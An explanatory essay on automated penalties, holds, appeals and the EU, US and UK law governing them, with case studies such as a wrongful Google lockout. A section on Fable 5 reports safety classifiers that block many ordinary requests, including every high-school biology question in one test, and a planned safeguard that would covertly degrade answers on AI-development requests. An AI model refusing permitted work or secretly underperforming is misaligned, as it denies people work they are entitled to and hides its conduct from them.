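The mildest measure is a label or warning, which leaves the post or account working. The next is reduced service, such as showing a post to fewer people. A hold pending proof stops a particular action until someone settles the doubt. Examples are Discord's intended pause on uploads and the card blocks that replaced Bank of America's freezes. A suspension closes the whole account but keeps its contents, and deletion destroys them. An operator can turn a suspension into a deletion later but can't do the reverse, so it usually loses little by waiting to delete.

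This order doesn't suit everyone. Reduced reach hardly matters to someone who posts for friends, but a small shop can lose most of its customers because of it.

### Notice before action, and penalties that expire

Advance notice lets innocent people stop a penalty before it harms them. It makes sense when a delay does little harm, as with the month that HMRC now gives families before it stops Child Benefit. It is unsafe when the person can use the notice period to do the harm that the penalty is meant to prevent. A thief who learns that a bank is about to freeze a stolen account will empty it first, and a platform shouldn't leave a credible death threat online while it waits for a reply.

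In such cases, an operator can impose a short hold without warning and explain it immediately afterwards. The operator should tell the user what it has restricted, which rule it applied and what evidence would settle the matter. It needn't reveal the exact signal that raised suspicion, since offenders would learn to avoid it.

A hold placed without warning should also expire unless a reviewer confirms it. Suppose a bank's software can delay a payment for 24 hours and only a person can extend the delay. If reviewers fall behind, the bank has to release payments and bear the risk of fraud, which gives it a reason to hire more reviewers. Without the time limit, customers would have to wait for the backlog to clear. But a wave of fraud could fill the queue, and fraudulent payments could then get through when the holds expire. Where the loss would be permanent, it may be better to replace an expired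 hold with a milder restriction, such as a limit on the amount.

Emergency thresholds need an end date too. Meta was still using its lower thresholds for Israel and Gaza 65 days after the attack that prompted them. If they had expired after two weeks, Meta would have had to justify each renewal with current evidence. The operator also has to test that expiry works. Discord's bug kept bans in place after reviewers had cleared the users.

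### Google's wrongful lockout in November 2026

On 28 November 2026 a developer called Noah posted a screenshot of his disabled Google account, and millions of people saw it. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that Noah had been trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, Google's coding app. Many developers concluded that they could lose their entire account for using Google's AI tools. Google replied that systems that look for hijacking or abuse had suspended the account by mistake, and that the suspension had nothing to do with AI use.

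IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026) reports Noah's own explanation that the account had been inactive for some time before he activated a trial. Sudden activity on a dormant account is a reasonable sign of hijacking, but it becomes weaker evidence if a popular new product brings many people back to old accounts. Google hasn't said whether this happened, and one case can't establish it.

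The notice gave Noah little idea of what to prove. *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the notice linked Noah's account to a group of accounts that had broken Google's policies and suggested that a bot might have created Noah's account. It also warned that Google would consider deleting the account from 24 October 2027, which left nearly eleven months to correct the mistake.

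The lockout was severe because one flag cut off access to many services. Someone who loses a Google account loses Gmail, Photos and Drive, and may lose access to other companies' services that use the account for sign-in or password resets. In this case the account was a secondary one, and Google restored it within a day.

A penalty on one service can also affect others. Sharma describes another developer, Ed Andersen, who said Google froze his Payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. He said the freeze stopped his advertising income and suspended his YouTube channel from the programme that pays creators. Andersen argued that Google should block individual services instead of entire accounts.

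When Google suspects hijacking, locking the owner out of every service can be justified for a few minutes, because a thief who controls the email can reset the owner's other passwords. The lockout becomes harder to justify the longer the owner has no way to prove their identity. Google announced that it would expand verification by text message from 1 December, which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said would let more people resolve such problems "in seconds, without waiting on us". If a code restores an account in two minutes instead of a day, the lockout is 720 times shorter.

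Text messages don't help people who have lost the phone number on file, and they offer weaker protection against a thief who has taken over the number. Google also promised to reduce false positives, and said that people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity would normally get a warning and then lose only that service. It didn't say how many lockouts had been wrongful. As Sharma points out, Noah had a viral post and could directly contact someone at Google DeepMind, while most people have only the appeal form.

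### Sending some requests to a weaker model

A provider can also reduce service for a single request. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a language model, with classifiers that flag requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests, and the user is notified. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers cautious and acknowledged that they would flag harmless requests.

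This penalty is mild only if the second model answers. Anthropic's apps switched models automatically, but customers who used the model through their own software got a refusal unless they had set up the fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the ones Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. The flags were the same in both cases, so the gap of nearly 38 points came from the choice of penalty.

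At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure counts all flagged sessions, whether or not the flag was correct, so it is not a false-positive rate. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unsigned test from June, measured false positives more directly. The classifiers blocked 43 of 120 ordinary exam questions (36%), including all 15 on high-school biology but none of the 15 on computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Five of the test's eight subjects were close to topics the safeguards cover, so 36% is not an estimate for everyday use, but the biology results do show how broad that filter was.

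Anthropic made that filter broad on purpose. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the filter blocked almost all biology requests because misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a narrower one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The cost rule supports this reasoning when the penalty is a slightly weaker answer to a student's question, but supports it less well for professional biologists, who could hardly use the model for their work.

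Later changes made some safeguards trigger more often and others less often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In August, a retrained biology classifier cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, though requests in fields such as virology and toxicology were still switched. The 85% figure doesn't show how many of the remaining switches were mistakes, so it isn't a false-positive rate either. paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) reports that cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1, released in September, lowered the model's score on a coding benchmark by 5.1 points, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

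According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a notice appears at each switch, and the user can return to the stronger model or send feedback. If the user does not switch back, the weaker model stays in use for the rest of the conversation, so one false positive can affect many later answers. Files and search results can also trigger a switch, even if the user typed nothing suspicious. The latest version, Fable 5.2, keeps its cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but Anthropic invites organisations with beneficial uses to apply for Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

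Anthropic originally planned a safeguard that would make Fable 5 less effective, without telling the user, at some requests about developing advanced AI models. After an outcry, it made the safeguard visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff", as the software developer Simon Willison recorded. Users who don't know about a penalty can't contest it, so the operator doesn't receive the complaints that might reveal its mistakes.

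### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), as reproduced by Prighter, requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons and a right to appeal, and to have qualified staff supervise appeal decisions. Platforms must also explain the result and tell the user about outside dispute bodies. Under Article 21, these certified bodies charge users little or nothing and normally have 90 days to decide, but they can't impose a binding settlement on a platform.

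Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after a warning and for a reasonable period. A platform can't decide on a suspension by counting matches alone, because it must consider how much illegal content the user posted, what share of their posts it made up, how serious it was and, where possible, what the user intended.

The right of appeal covers services that spread users' content to the public. The Act's recitals exclude email from that category, so an EU resident has a clearer right of appeal over a lost YouTube channel than over a lost Gmail account. Article 12, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, applies more widely. It requires a point of contact that doesn't rely solely on automated tools, but talking to a person doesn't guarantee a review of the decision.

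A separate law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent. Where the operator relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

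In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company whose score had contributed to a lender refusing a loan. The lender had made the final decision, but the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could cover a vendor's fraud score if a bank's staff almost always follow it.

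In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22. Under the proposal, a company could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) records negotiations between governments in February. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* shows the proposal before two committees in the spring. The existing Article 22 applies until an amendment takes effect.

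The Platform Work Directive gives stronger protection to people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the time the decision takes effect, and answer a request for review within two weeks. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. Workers in a country that missed the deadline may have to wait for these protections, because a directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies.

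### How often appeals succeed

The European Commission reports that users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own appeal systems over two years and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. It also reports that outside dispute bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

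As with other appeal figures, neither percentage is an error rate for all penalties, because people who go to an outside body are likely to be especially persistent or to have strong cases. Some reversals also have nothing to do with the merits. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, reported in 2025 that it had overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions it ruled on, but this included cases that users won by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content.

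Outside dispute bodies review too few cases to correct a faulty rule's errors one by one. If such a rule caused 0.1% of TikTok's EU removals in the first half of 2026, it would produce about 104,000 wrongful removals, more than 50 times the number of disputes these bodies reviewed in the first half of 2025.

### What US and UK law require

US law gives people no general right to appeal the loss of a social-media account, but it regulates payment errors in detail. Under Regulation E, a bank that receives a timely complaint about an unauthorised electronic transfer must investigate promptly and normally decide within 10 business days. It can usually take up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the disputed money to the customer within those 10 days. The customer can use the money in the meantime, and the bank can take it back if it finds no error. Some cases, such as new accounts, have longer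 limits.

Regulation E therefore makes the bank bear much of the cost of a slow investigation, but Bank of America's filter shifted that cost to customers. The regulation covers disputed transfers, not account freezes in general, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also had to rely on a broader ban on unfair practices to penalise the bank for the freezes.

The US Constitution may require notice and a hearing before public benefits stop. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state ended welfare payments, because a recipient wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on during an appeal. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court weighed the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, the value of extra safeguards and the government's costs, and required no such hearing before the government ended disability benefits. An operator should make a similar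 calculation when it chooses a penalty.

The UK loosened its rules on automated decisions with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the changes took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now make most significant decisions by software alone, without having to qualify for one of the old exceptions. They must tell people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data.

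Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". That wording matters for schemes like the Child Benefit one, in which staff approved almost every match. But HMRC's suspensions in 2025 came before the change, and the new safeguards would not have required HMRC to warn families first.

### Whether any law requires a halt

Most of these rights protect people one at a time. If a broken rule penalises 100,000 people, an operator can explain each penalty, correct those that are successfully appealed and still leave the rule running. None of these laws sets an error rate at which enforcement must stop.

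Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must suspend it if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk category includes systems that help public authorities grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. Its entry on credit scoring excludes financial fraud detection, and ordinary social-media moderation isn't on the list. A fixed rule that people wrote by hand may not count as AI under the Act.

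The duty to suspend these systems doesn't apply yet. iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* reports that the amendments postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The Platform Work Directive requires companies to fix a system whose decisions have infringed workers' rights or, if appropriate, to stop using it. But the directive lets the company decide whether it needs to stop, and the company has to evaluate its systems only every two years.

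Data-protection regulators can also ban a use of personal data, and consumer groups can ask EU courts to stop an unlawful practice. The encyclopedia article *Digital Services Act* says that, as a last resort, the Commission can request the temporary suspension of a whole service. This requires serious harm and criminal offences that threaten people's lives or safety, and it would close the platform instead of switching off one faulty rule.

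Regulators can act too late to limit the damage. In July 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau barred Bank of America from relying solely on its fraud filter, 13 months after the bank had stopped using the filter alone to deny complaints.
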